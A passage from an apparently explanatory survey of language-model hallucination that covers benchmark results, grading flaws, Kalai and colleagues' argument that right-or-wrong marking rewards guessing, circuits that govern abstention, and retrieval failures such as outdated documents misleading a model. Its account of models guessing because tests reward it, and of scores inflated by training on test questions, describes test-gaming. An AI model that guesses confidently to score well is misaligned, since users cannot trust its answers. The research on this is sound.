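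Accuracy on the same version of the test then rose quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 67.2% for Claude Fable 5.1 in September, compared with 65.4% for Fable 5. But when Fable 5.1 did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more often than Fable 5 did, and the two changes cancelled out in the net score. The table gives these results and uses "about" to mark figures calculated from the published ones.

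| Model | Version of the test | Correct | Incorrect | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | first, Nov 2025 | 16% | about 22% | 26% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | first, Nov 2025 | 39% | about 49% | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | first, Nov 2025 | 36% | about 31% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | first, Sept 2026 | 65.4% | about 22% | 63.6% | about 43 |
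| Claude Fable 5.1 | first, Sept 2026 | 67.2% | about 24% | 72.6% | about 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1, late 2026 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 |

The last row is not strictly comparable with the others because Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 in October 2026, which removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated the leading models. Most models score lower on version 1.1 than on the original, so the change is unlikely to explain the rise to 67 and, if anything, probably hides some of the improvement.

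The leading Claude models now make far fewer false statements on this test, mainly because they answer more questions correctly. Claude 4.1 Opus gave wrong answers to about 31% of the questions and Fable 5.2, a year later, to about 12%. But among the questions each model did not answer correctly, Fable 5.2 gave a wrong answer, rather than no answer, at least as often as Claude 4.1 Opus.

Other developers have cut guessing sharply. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest rate on version 1.1, 4%. Carbon's rate was 11% at high effort in late October, so the rate depends on the effort setting as well as the model. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, so a low rate doesn't show that a model knows much.

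OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% in September, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found no loss of accuracy. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a rate of 59% in November. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on accuracy than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

The Fable scores include some answers from another model. When its safety filters flag a message, Anthropic's service can send it to a different model, and Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 with this mechanism on. Another model handled about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's overall index, mostly scientific questions from tests that included AA-Omniscience.

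### Wrong answer keys, automatic graders and the choice of questions

Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of SimpleQA's questions to estimate how many of its answer keys were faulty. That person's answers matched the key 94.4% of the time. About half of the mismatches came from faults in the set, such as an ambiguous question or sources that disagreed, so the team estimated that about 3% of the whole set was faulty. In 2025 Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google released SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned set of 1,000 questions, after finding wrong answers, near-duplicates and an uneven spread of topics in the original.

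Jackson and colleagues don't estimate what share of AA-Omniscience's answer keys are wrong, but even a small share would matter now that the best models make few errors. If 3% of the keys were wrong and Fable 5.2 had answered those questions correctly, a quarter of its apparent errors would be correct answers, and its hallucination rate would be 50% instead of 57%.

Removing saturated questions makes this problem worse. When the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong, so the question never looks easy and stays in the test while sound questions are removed. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original. If every faulty question survived a cut of that size, their share would double.

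Automatic graders also make mistakes. In 2020, Roberts and colleagues used scoring that mostly looked for matching words, and it rejected many acceptable answers. A language model used as a grader can accept "Michelle" as the name of Barack Obama's wife, but it still needs rules for borderline cases, and the rules for AA-Omniscience are inconsistent. In one worked example, the answer key is 100 million and the reply "100.2 million" counts as correct. In another, the key is 28 and "28.1 million" counts as only partially correct, because it gives more detail than the key. The reply "1.5" counts as incorrect where the key is version 1.5.0 of a software library.

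Grading can also miss errors in hedged replies. In one example from the grading instructions, a model is asked who first proposed a thought experiment in philosophy. It answers that it does not know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is right, and the reply counts as not attempted. By the same rule, the grader would not record an error if a model said it did not know and then named two wrong people.

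Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed with human graders more than the three other models they tried. Changes in grading can still affect the scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) updated several tests in August 2026, including this one, and reported slightly higher scores and largely unchanged rankings. Fable 5 scored 40 in June and about 43 when calculated from its September figures, and the update may account for some of the difference.

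The choice of questions probably affects the results most. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they used leading models' replies to make sure the set was hard enough. Most people ask chatbots easier questions, and the hallucination rate leaves out every question the model got right, so a rate of 57% on this test does not mean that 57% of a chatbot's everyday answers are false.

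The questions are all in English, and many come from American and British sources. GPT-5 wrote and filtered the questions, which may favour related models that phrase things in a similar way. The overall score doesn't show differences between subjects. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus did best on law and software, GPT-5.1 on business, and Grok 4 on health and science.

Developers could also inflate a score by training a model on the questions. To prevent this, Artificial Analysis has published only a tenth of the original set. When it launched version 1.1, it compared the scores of 86 models on the public and private questions. The two sets of scores matched closely, and the average public score was 0.2 points lower. If developers had widely trained on the published questions, the public scores should have been higher.

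### Checking longer answers claim by claim

People often ask chatbots for explanations, summaries and biographies, which contain many claims. A single grade of "correct" or "incorrect" for the whole text would not distinguish a biography with one wrong date from an entirely invented one. In 2023, Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced FActScore, which grades each claim separately.

To score a text, a person or a language model first splits it into single claims and replaces words such as "she" with names, so that each claim makes sense alone. A search then finds relevant passages in a trusted collection (FActScore uses Wikipedia). Finally, a judge decides whether the passages support each claim. The score is the percentage of claims that the passages support.

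The sentence "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie and Ernest Rutherford" contains four claims: that she was born in Warsaw, that she won a share of that prize, that Pierre Curie shared it, and that Rutherford did. The last is false, since the third winner was Henri Becquerel. Three of the four claims are true, so the sentence scores 75%.

Min and colleagues had people fact-check biographies written by several systems. The early 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58%. They also built an automatic version of the check, whose estimates differed from the human scores by less than 2 percentage points.

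FActScore counts a claim as an error if Wikipedia does not support it, whether the claim is false or merely missing from Wikipedia. Missing claims will be common for obscure people with short articles. FActScore also does not measure how much a text covers, so a biography consisting only of "Marie Curie was a scientist" would score 100%.

Wei, Yang and colleagues at Google dealt with both problems in 2024. Their checker, SAFE, searches the web instead of Wikipedia. Their score combines precision *P*, the share of claims that the evidence supports, with recall *R*, the number of supported claims divided by the number *K* that a reader would want, up to a maximum of 1:

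$$F_1@K=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If *K* is 50, a text with 10 claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, so it scores 0.33. A text with 50 claims, 45 of them supported, scores 0.9, though the other five may be false.

SAFE, an automatic checker, agreed with human checkers on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers rechecked 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76 of them. People checking claims one after another also make mistakes, so agreement with them is an imperfect test of an automatic checker.

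By August 2025 OpenAI was using this kind of check on prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations. A language model with web access extracted claims from the replies and looked for errors. In the system card released with GPT-5, OpenAI reported that 4.5% of the claims made by GPT-5's reasoning version contained an error, compared with 12.7% for its predecessor o3. The models could search the web in this test, so these are not closed-book rates. People agreed with the automatic checker on 75% of the claims. With that much disagreement, the comparison between the two models is more reliable than either percentage.

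A text with hundreds of claims can have a low error rate and still contain a harmful error, so some newer tests treat one serious error as a failure. Artificial Analysis runs a set of 120 legal tasks in which a model writes documents from supplied sources. Three judges compare each result with the sources, and if they find a material hallucination, the task scores zero regardless of the rest of the work. The judges look for departures from the sources, which may themselves be wrong.

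### Questions about things that do not exist

Claim-by-claim checking works badly on obscure subjects because there is little evidence to check against. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) avoids this problem by asking models about things that do not exist. Any information a model gives about an invented thing is false, so the test needs no answer key.

Researchers created 62,411 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" (from "nuclear chemistry"), "Battle for Wagner" and "Delta Air train crash". They kept only those that appeared nowhere in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They then asked models whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated or took place. A judge model decided whether the model had abstained in each reply. The hallucination rate is the share of all replies in which the model did not abstain,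 so it is not comparable with the rate for AA-Omniscience.

Six widely used open models, each with 7 to 12 billion parameters, treated an invented thing as real in 16.2% of replies when asked directly whether it existed, and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. Asking what something means implies that it exists, and the models often answered as if it did. Overall rates ranged from 7.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Google's Gemma 3 12B. When asked where the invented Delta Air train crash happened, Gemma placed it in North Tarrytown, New York, and gave it a second name.

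Newer and larger models did not always do better. Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of the most recent models tested, explained 41.6% of the invented terms, compared with 37.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Llama's 70-billion-parameter model explained 50.9%, and its 8-billion-parameter model explained 26.4%. Specialist training had mixed effects. A medical version of Gemma gave false information about invented medical terms much less often than the general model. SaulLM, a legal model, gave false information for 89.7% of invented legal questions, compared with 63.8% for the model it was built from. Jung and Gonen did not test the strongest models of late 2026, so these figures do not measure how often those models make the same mistake.

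A model could do well on this test by declining every question. Jung and Gonen therefore asked about real things too. They found that the models that declined most often on invented subjects also tended to decline more on common ones, so their good performance may be partly due to general caution.

Results from tests on invented subjects appear to carry over to rare subjects that exist. Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and subject type. Abstention rates for invented subjects had a correlation of 0.78 with those for rare subjects and 0.31 with those for common subjects. This makes testing with invented subjects useful in fields such as medicine and law, where important terms may appear only a few times in the training text.

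Some of the supposedly invented things may be real. A web search on part of the set flagged 4.6% of the names as existing, though removing them did not change the findings. The judge also misses some false statements, because it checks only whether a reply abstains. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstaining replies and found false information about related subjects in 11 of them. One reply stated that the model knew of no Delta Air train crash, but then described a Delta plane grounded in 2017 by a derailment near Atlanta's airport. The researchers marked this description as a hallucination.

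## Why models guess instead of declining to answer

The tests in the previous section let models reply that they did not know, but many still gave wrong answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues trace this guessing to two causes. Pretraining produces models that make up facts they had no chance to learn, even if the training text contains no errors. Developers then judge the models with tests that reward a lucky guess and give nothing for "I don't know". The team, most of whom worked at OpenAI, added an experiment and published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

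### Producing statements and classifying them

The argument about pretraining starts with the task of deciding whether a given statement is valid, which looks easier than writing one. Any language model can do this, if imperfectly, because it assigns a probability to every text. One can accept a statement if its probability is high enough and reject it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that if this classifier makes many mistakes, the model must also produce many false statements. Producing only valid statements is therefore at least as hard as recognising them.

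Take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, *V*, and errors, *E*. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a text $x$ in the training data, which contain no errors, and let $\hat p(x)$ be the probability that the trained model produces it. Then for any model

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta .$$

- err is the model's error rate, the total probability it gives to texts in *E*.
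- err<sub>iiv</sub> (for "is it valid") is the share of texts that the classifier gets wrong. Half of its test texts come from the training data, and half are errors picked at random. It accepts a text if $\hat p(x)$ is above $1/|E|$.
- $|V|/|E|$ is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is usually small, because there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- $\delta$ is $|\hat p(A)-p(A)|$, where *A* is the set of texts the classifier accepts. It measures how far the model is from producing those texts as often as they occur in the training data. A model with a small $\delta$ is well calibrated in this limited sense.

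The classifier can accept an error or reject a valid text. If it accepts an error, the model gave that error a probability above $1/|E|$. The same error makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the classifier's test, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's. If the classifier rejects valid texts, the model gave each of them a probability of at most $1/|E|$. Suppose those texts make up a fifth of the training data. Then about a fifth of a well-calibrated model's output also consists of texts with probabilities this low. The valid ones can make up only a little of that fifth, and errors make up the rest.

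Suppose, for example, that people ask a model for the birthdays of strangers whom its training text never mentions. Leaving out leap years, each question has 364 wrong answers and one right one. In the training text, the answer to such a question is normally a date, so the model gives a date too. It has no information about which date is right, so it gives each one a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half of its test wrong. Each question has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.005. No reply is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The inequality therefore gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 0.005 = 0.995. The true rate is 364/365, or 0.997.

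Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. If a model gave the accepted texts too much or too little probability in total, scaling all their probabilities down or up a little would reduce its average penalty on the training data. Training that can make such simple adjustments will keep making them until $\delta$ is close to zero. This fits OpenAI's measurements, in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after post-training.

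### Facts that appear only once

Real training text does contain many birthdays, so the next step is to estimate how many are missing. Let *N* be the number of training examples and let sr, the singleton rate, be the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by *N*. For birthdays, Kalai and colleagues prove that with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{364}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta .$$

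Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is then 0.2. Subtracting the next two terms, about 0.005 and 0.015, leaves 0.18, so a perfectly calibrated model gets at least 18% of birthdays wrong. It need not do much worse, because the team also describes a procedure that produces a calibrated model with an error rate of at most about 20.1% in this example. The bound is useful only for large amounts of text, because with 10,000 statements the third term alone would be 0.9.

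The once-seen facts are used to estimate how many facts the model has never seen, and they are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimation method in 1953, and it goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthday statements collected so far concern people who appear only once, then about a fifth of further statements will probably concern people who have not appeared at all, and the model has to guess those birthdays. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the bound, without questions or the option of abstaining, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

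The proof makes the strong assumptions that the training text contains no errors and that there is only one way to write each fact. It also assumes that each question has a single right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, so no pattern can help the model, and that people ask about each subject as often as it comes up in the training text. Some of these assumptions probably make the bound too low for real models, since mistakes in the training text should lead to more errors. Others may make it too high. For example, a person's name gives some clue to their nationality, and Kalai and Vempala acknowledged that the messiness of the real world might reduce the minimum error rate.

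Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by varying the share of once-seen facts in the training data. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of once-seen records rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records in the models' output rose from about 0% to about 50%. This increase was smaller than the share of once-seen records alone would suggest, but the models also became less well calibrated, which lowers the bound.

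They then deliberately made models miscalibrated by repeating some training examples, in some cases as few as 5%. This cut false statements by up to 40%. In language models trained further on short biographies, it reduced false statements significantly in six of eight set-ups. These results support the theory's claim that calibration and errors trade off against each other. The published article lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of the Georgia Institute of Technology, which match Kalai and Vempala, so the study is not a fully independent check.

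The bound, which is the theory's best-known result, is of little use for facts that the training text repeats. Nearly every country's capital appears many times, so the singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get capitals wrong. But the titles of real books and articles also tend to appear many times, in CVs, catalogues and other people's references, and models still often invent titles. The same may be true of court judgments, which later judgments cite. The bound therefore does not explain some of the best-documented errors, such as the false references in Deloitte's report.

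Kalai and colleagues attribute invented references to a different cause, which is that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. They give letter counting as a clearer example of a model badly suited to its task. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so most of the letters are not separate in its input. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

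### Rare facts

Models also make mistakes about facts that appear in their training data, especially rare ones. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many training documents mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of quiz questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so the rare questions were not simply harder.

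Kandpal and colleagues tested whether the documents caused the difference by training a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but barely changed on those with few, which the model had mostly got wrong the first time. The method was crude, because it removed about 30% of the training text, and only a third of a sample of the documents counted as relevant contained enough information to answer the question.

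In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made smaller changes. They took two sizes of OLMo 2, an open model, and repeated a stretch of training from a point saved early in pretraining, using edited text. Replacing the documents that mentioned both the subject and the object of a fact made the model less likely to learn it, but accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than if the model had always chosen the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either one stopped the learning completely, but required changing 17% to 44% of the documents. When the researchers instead took documents that mentioned both from a later stretch and moved them earlier, the model learned more of the facts early. Such documents help the model learn facts, but it also learns from other text, perhaps including what it read earlier.

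Researchers can count exactly how often a model has seen an invented fact, because it appears nowhere else. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes an experiment in which such facts were added to the pretraining text of models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy rose steeply over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. These models are small by current standards, and larger ones probably need fewer exposures.

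A common association can also lead a model to the wrong answer. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) trained existing models further on invented biographies in which one association appeared more often than another. The greater the imbalance, the more the models favoured the candidate with the more frequent association. This happened in all nine combinations of model and random seed, but the effect was about ten times larger in Ministral than in Llama. This effect may help explain why BERT-large ranked Rome above Florence as a composer's birthplace.

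A model can give a wrong answer about a fact it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the text just before it in the article. By this measure, GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. The study also asked about each fact in four ways, two of them reversed so that the original subject became the answer. Without time to reason, the same models failed to recall 25% to 33% of the facts.

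The leading models stored rare facts nearly as often as popular ones, but their recall of rare facts was often more than 25 percentage points lower. When the models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. Developers could therefore turn some wrong guesses into right answers, rather than only replacing them with "I don't know". This probably does not extend to the rarest facts, such as a birthday that appears in one local obituary, because developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in training.

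### How right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Developers can use post-training to teach a model to decline when it is unsure, but most of the tests they use to compare models discourage this. Suppose a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing. If a model's best guess has a probability *q* of being right, guessing earns *q* points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. A random guess at someone's birthday, for example, earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Guessing never scores worse than abstaining, and it scores better on average whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

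Kalai and colleagues looked at ten tests from popular leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, might score "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors. They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini (20.6% versus 16.0%), but it also gave wrong answers to 76.8% of the questions, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini.

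Their proposal is to choose a confidence threshold *t* and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. An answer is then worth, on average,

$$q-(1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{q-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if *q* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 version misprints it as 2). A guess with a 60% chance of being right is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model does better to abstain. The table gives the value of three guesses under different thresholds.

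| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | 60% guess | 80% guess | 95% guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong marking) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Some national exams, including India's entrance exam for engineering colleges, have long penalised wrong answers. The net score on AA-Omniscience also deducts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust its caution to the stakes. A model can't tell from an ordinary test question whether to guess, whereas a student in an exam knows. Kalai and colleagues also want to add penalties to the tests that developers already care about, because specialised tests of hallucination get less attention.

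### What happens inside the model

The theory does not depend on how a model works internally. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that affect whether it answers. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families, on answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, and others came with documents that lacked the necessary information.

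Before writing its first token, a model scores every token it could write. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that could begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among those that could begin a reply such as "don't know" or "insufficient evidence". A positive margin suggests that the model will answer. The sign of the margin matched what the models did in 97.6% of cases.

The margins show that the models have some information about which questions they cannot answer. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one has the higher margin about 81% of the time. But the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. This share ranged from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

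To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and each MLP sublayer, the components that make up a model's layers. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. During training they also pushed all the gates to open in one run and to close in another, and looked for components whose gates resisted. These made up 5.2% of the components in the median model. Those that promote answering tend to be in earlier layers, and those that promote abstaining in later ones.

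The researchers then changed the strength of each group of components. Amplifying the abstention components up to threefold cut the rate at which models answered unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the rate at which they declined answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplifying the answering components raised the first rate to 41.8% and lowered the second to 21.0%. Amplifying the answering components tenfold almost stopped the models from declining answerable questions, but amplifying the abstention components even 1,000-fold did not stop them from answering unanswerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the signal to abstain comes late and is often too weak to overcome the build-up towards an answer.

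Removing the abstention components made the models answer more often, as expected, but so did removing the answering components. In the second case, switches from declining to answering (31.7%) far outnumbered switches the other way (3.4%), and the margin became much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. The answering components therefore appear to carry information about whether a question has an answer, as well as pushing the model to give one.

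A small program that reads the activity of both groups can decide whether to answer better than the model itself. It was right in 81.4% of cases, 12.2 percentage points more than the margin alone, and it wrongly declined 12.7% of answerable questions instead of 32.0%. The study covers wrong answers only to questions that cannot be answered, not to questions such as a real person's birthday, which somebody knows but the model may never have read.

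### Whether the theory applies to the models people use

A model that always says "I don't know" never states anything false, but this does not contradict the inequality. In the birthday example, the training text answers with a date and this model never does, so $\delta$ is 1 and the inequality only requires an error rate of at least −0.005. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, goes through this and other models that make no errors. Kalai and colleagues give a more useful example, a program that answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The theory implies only that such a program cannot closely imitate its training text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain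 when they are uncertain.

For the same reason, the bound applies to base models, which have had only pretraining. The chatbots people use have also had post-training, which can make a model less well calibrated in the sense of $\delta$. A good chatbot should be less well calibrated in this sense, because it should decline to answer where the training text would have given a date. The inequality sets no useful minimum for such a model, so any explanation of why chatbots still guess has to rely on the argument about marking, which has weaker support. Kalai and colleagues show that the usual marks favour guessing. Developers plausibly choose models with those marks in mind, but Kalai and colleagues do not show how much of the guessing this causes.

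Recent models suggest that tests that score answers only as right or wrong are not the whole reason models guess. Some developers have sharply reduced guessing on AA-Omniscience, in OpenAI's case without losing accuracy, which would be surprising if the pressure from such tests were overwhelming. But AA-Omniscience penalises wrong answers, so the reductions could also be evidence that developers respond to how tests are scored. The published scores do not show which interpretation is right.

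Models that know more will guess less, but they will still need to abstain when nobody can find the answer, as with the birthday of someone who has never made it public. Even when a model has a search tool, right-or-wrong marking still rewards it for guessing if the search finds nothing.

### Whether different marks would change behaviour

Changing how a test is marked does not by itself change a model, so for the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues tested whether models respond to a marking rule stated in the question. They gave four models the SimpleQA questions with and without a rule. They also tried a simple way to reduce guessing, in which a model answers twice, checks whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table gives average points per question.

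| Model | Right-or-wrong marks | Same, with double check | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated | Stated, with double check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The double check reduced errors, but it also lowered every model's score under ordinary scoring, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. Stating a penalty of 1 for wrong answers improved every model's score under that penalty, and adding the double check improved it further. The models also abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception.

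The double check also slightly raised accuracy when the instructions said that wrong answers carried no penalty. That comparison favors the double check a little, because in this condition the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

The models did not adjust nearly enough to the stated penalties. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the double check, so they would have done better to decline every question. They answered as if they were much more likely to be right than they were, and a stated penalty can only help a model that estimates its chances realistically.

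The experiment also changed only the instructions, not the training, so it doesn't show whether training and selecting models under these marks would make them guess less in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a model that is cautious only when told the penalty would still guess in most conversations.

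## False answers in open-domain question answering

People usually ask a question because they do not know the answer, so they have trouble recognizing a false one. They can check an answer against another source, but that takes much of the time the system was meant to save. Because true and false answers look alike, users have to check every answer to catch the few false ones.

### What a wrong answer costs

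Suppose two systems each receive 100 questions. System A answers 80 correctly and 15 wrongly, and declines 5. System B answers 60 correctly and 2 wrongly, and declines 38. About 16% of A's answers are wrong (15 of 95), compared with about 3% of B's (2 of 62).

If a right answer gains the user 1 point and a wrong one loses them *w* points, system A scores 80 − 15*w* and system B scores 60 − 2*w*, so B is better when *w* is more than 20/13 (about 1.5).

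The calculation changes if the user can check answers. Suppose each check loses the user 0.5 points and always exposes a wrong answer, and each uncaught wrong answer loses 10 points. Checking all of A's answers loses 47.5 points but prevents a loss of 150, so it is worth doing. Checking all of B's loses 31 points and prevents a loss of only 20, so the user does better to accept B's answers unchecked.

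| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Value if a wrong answer costs 1 | 65 | 58 |
| Value if a wrong answer costs 3 | 35 | 54 |
| Value if a wrong answer costs 10 | −70 | 40 |
| The same, with every answer checked | 32.5 | 29 |

A is worth less even when every answer is checked than B is when none are. The example assumes that the user loses nothing when a question is declined. If the user has to spend time looking elsewhere, A's disadvantage shrinks.

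### Four ways an open-book system can fail

Letting a model look things up prevents many false answers, but not all. An open-book system first turns the question into a search query. The retriever compares the query with the passages in a collection and returns the closest few. It may look for shared words or compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Some systems add a re-ranker, another model that improves the order of the passages. The reader then writes the answer from those passages.

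Suppose a shop has extended its returns period from 30 days to 60, and a customer asks its chatbot how long they have to return a coat. The chatbot could give a false answer in any of these ways:

- The retriever finds only pages about delivery, and the reader makes up a period.
- The retriever finds the right page, but the reader misreads it and gives the period for electrical goods.
- The retriever finds last year's page, and the reader accurately reports that customers have 30 days.
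- The retriever finds the current page, but the reader learned the old rule in training and answers 30 days anyway.

### When the evidence is missing

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests what models do when neither the documents nor their training can supply the answer. It uses the wiki for Minecraft, a computer game whose developers keep adding new items. The retriever could search only the 2,642 pages that existed on 31 March 2025, in their versions from that date. A language model wrote 700 questions that those pages answer and 300 about facts from pages created later. Another model checked the questions, and the researchers reviewed all the unanswerable ones by hand.

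One unanswerable question is how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the wiki did not cover the item until July 2025. Gemma 4 31B replied that the passages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond versions and did not contain the answer. Llama 3.3 70B, without retrieval, answered 8. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour was "not a recognized item in the game" and would provide 0 points. Thakur and colleagues accept only Gemma's reply as a correct abstention. An item's absence from old pages does not show that it doesn't exist now, and the person asking may have just seen it in the game.

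The table gives averages across 40 set-ups of 27 models, 13 of which were tested both with and without reasoning before the answer.

| | No retrieval | One search | Up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions correctly declined | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

A single search helped with both kinds of question. Letting the model search more than once added less than a point of accuracy and significantly reduced correct abstention in 30 of the 40 set-ups. For instance, after one search, GPT-OSS 120B declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube. After further searches, it answered using a passage about Magma Cubes. The extra passages may have given models more material for a wrong guess, but the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of the instructions for repeated searching.

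Among the 20 models with published parameter counts, larger models answered more accurately (rank correlation 0.60). Correct abstention was not significantly correlated with size (−0.24) or, across all 27 models, with release date (−0.16). A sample of 20 could easily have missed a moderate relationship with size. The release-date result changes if replies that deny the item exists, like Qwen's, count as abstentions. The study covered one game and did not include the strongest commercial models of late 2026.

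The same test gives a rough estimate of how many marks models lose by misreading passages. The retriever returned the passage the question was written from for 91% of the answerable questions, but average accuracy was only 68.5%. The models therefore earned at most about 75% of the available marks when they had the right passage, and that assumes they earned nothing on the other 9% of questions. Misreading probably accounts for only part of the loss, because the models declined some of these questions and the three models that graded the answers differed in strictness by up to 12 points.

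### When the passage is out of date

Search based on meaning is poor at telling old documents from current ones. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy amended from 30 days to 60. The two versions are almost equally similar to a question about the policy, so similarity does not reliably rank the current one first. *FRESCO* (2026) uses old versions of Wikipedia articles, and Wikidata facts with start and end dates, to test whether re-rankers can do better. Choosing the newest passage is not enough, because some current passages do not contain the answer.

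In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger measured the harm an outdated document can do. They collected 317 questions whose official answers had changed, covering medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court overturned a forty-year-old rule that courts should defer to federal agencies. The researchers then repeated the questions a model had answered correctly without documents, this time adding one genuine but outdated document.

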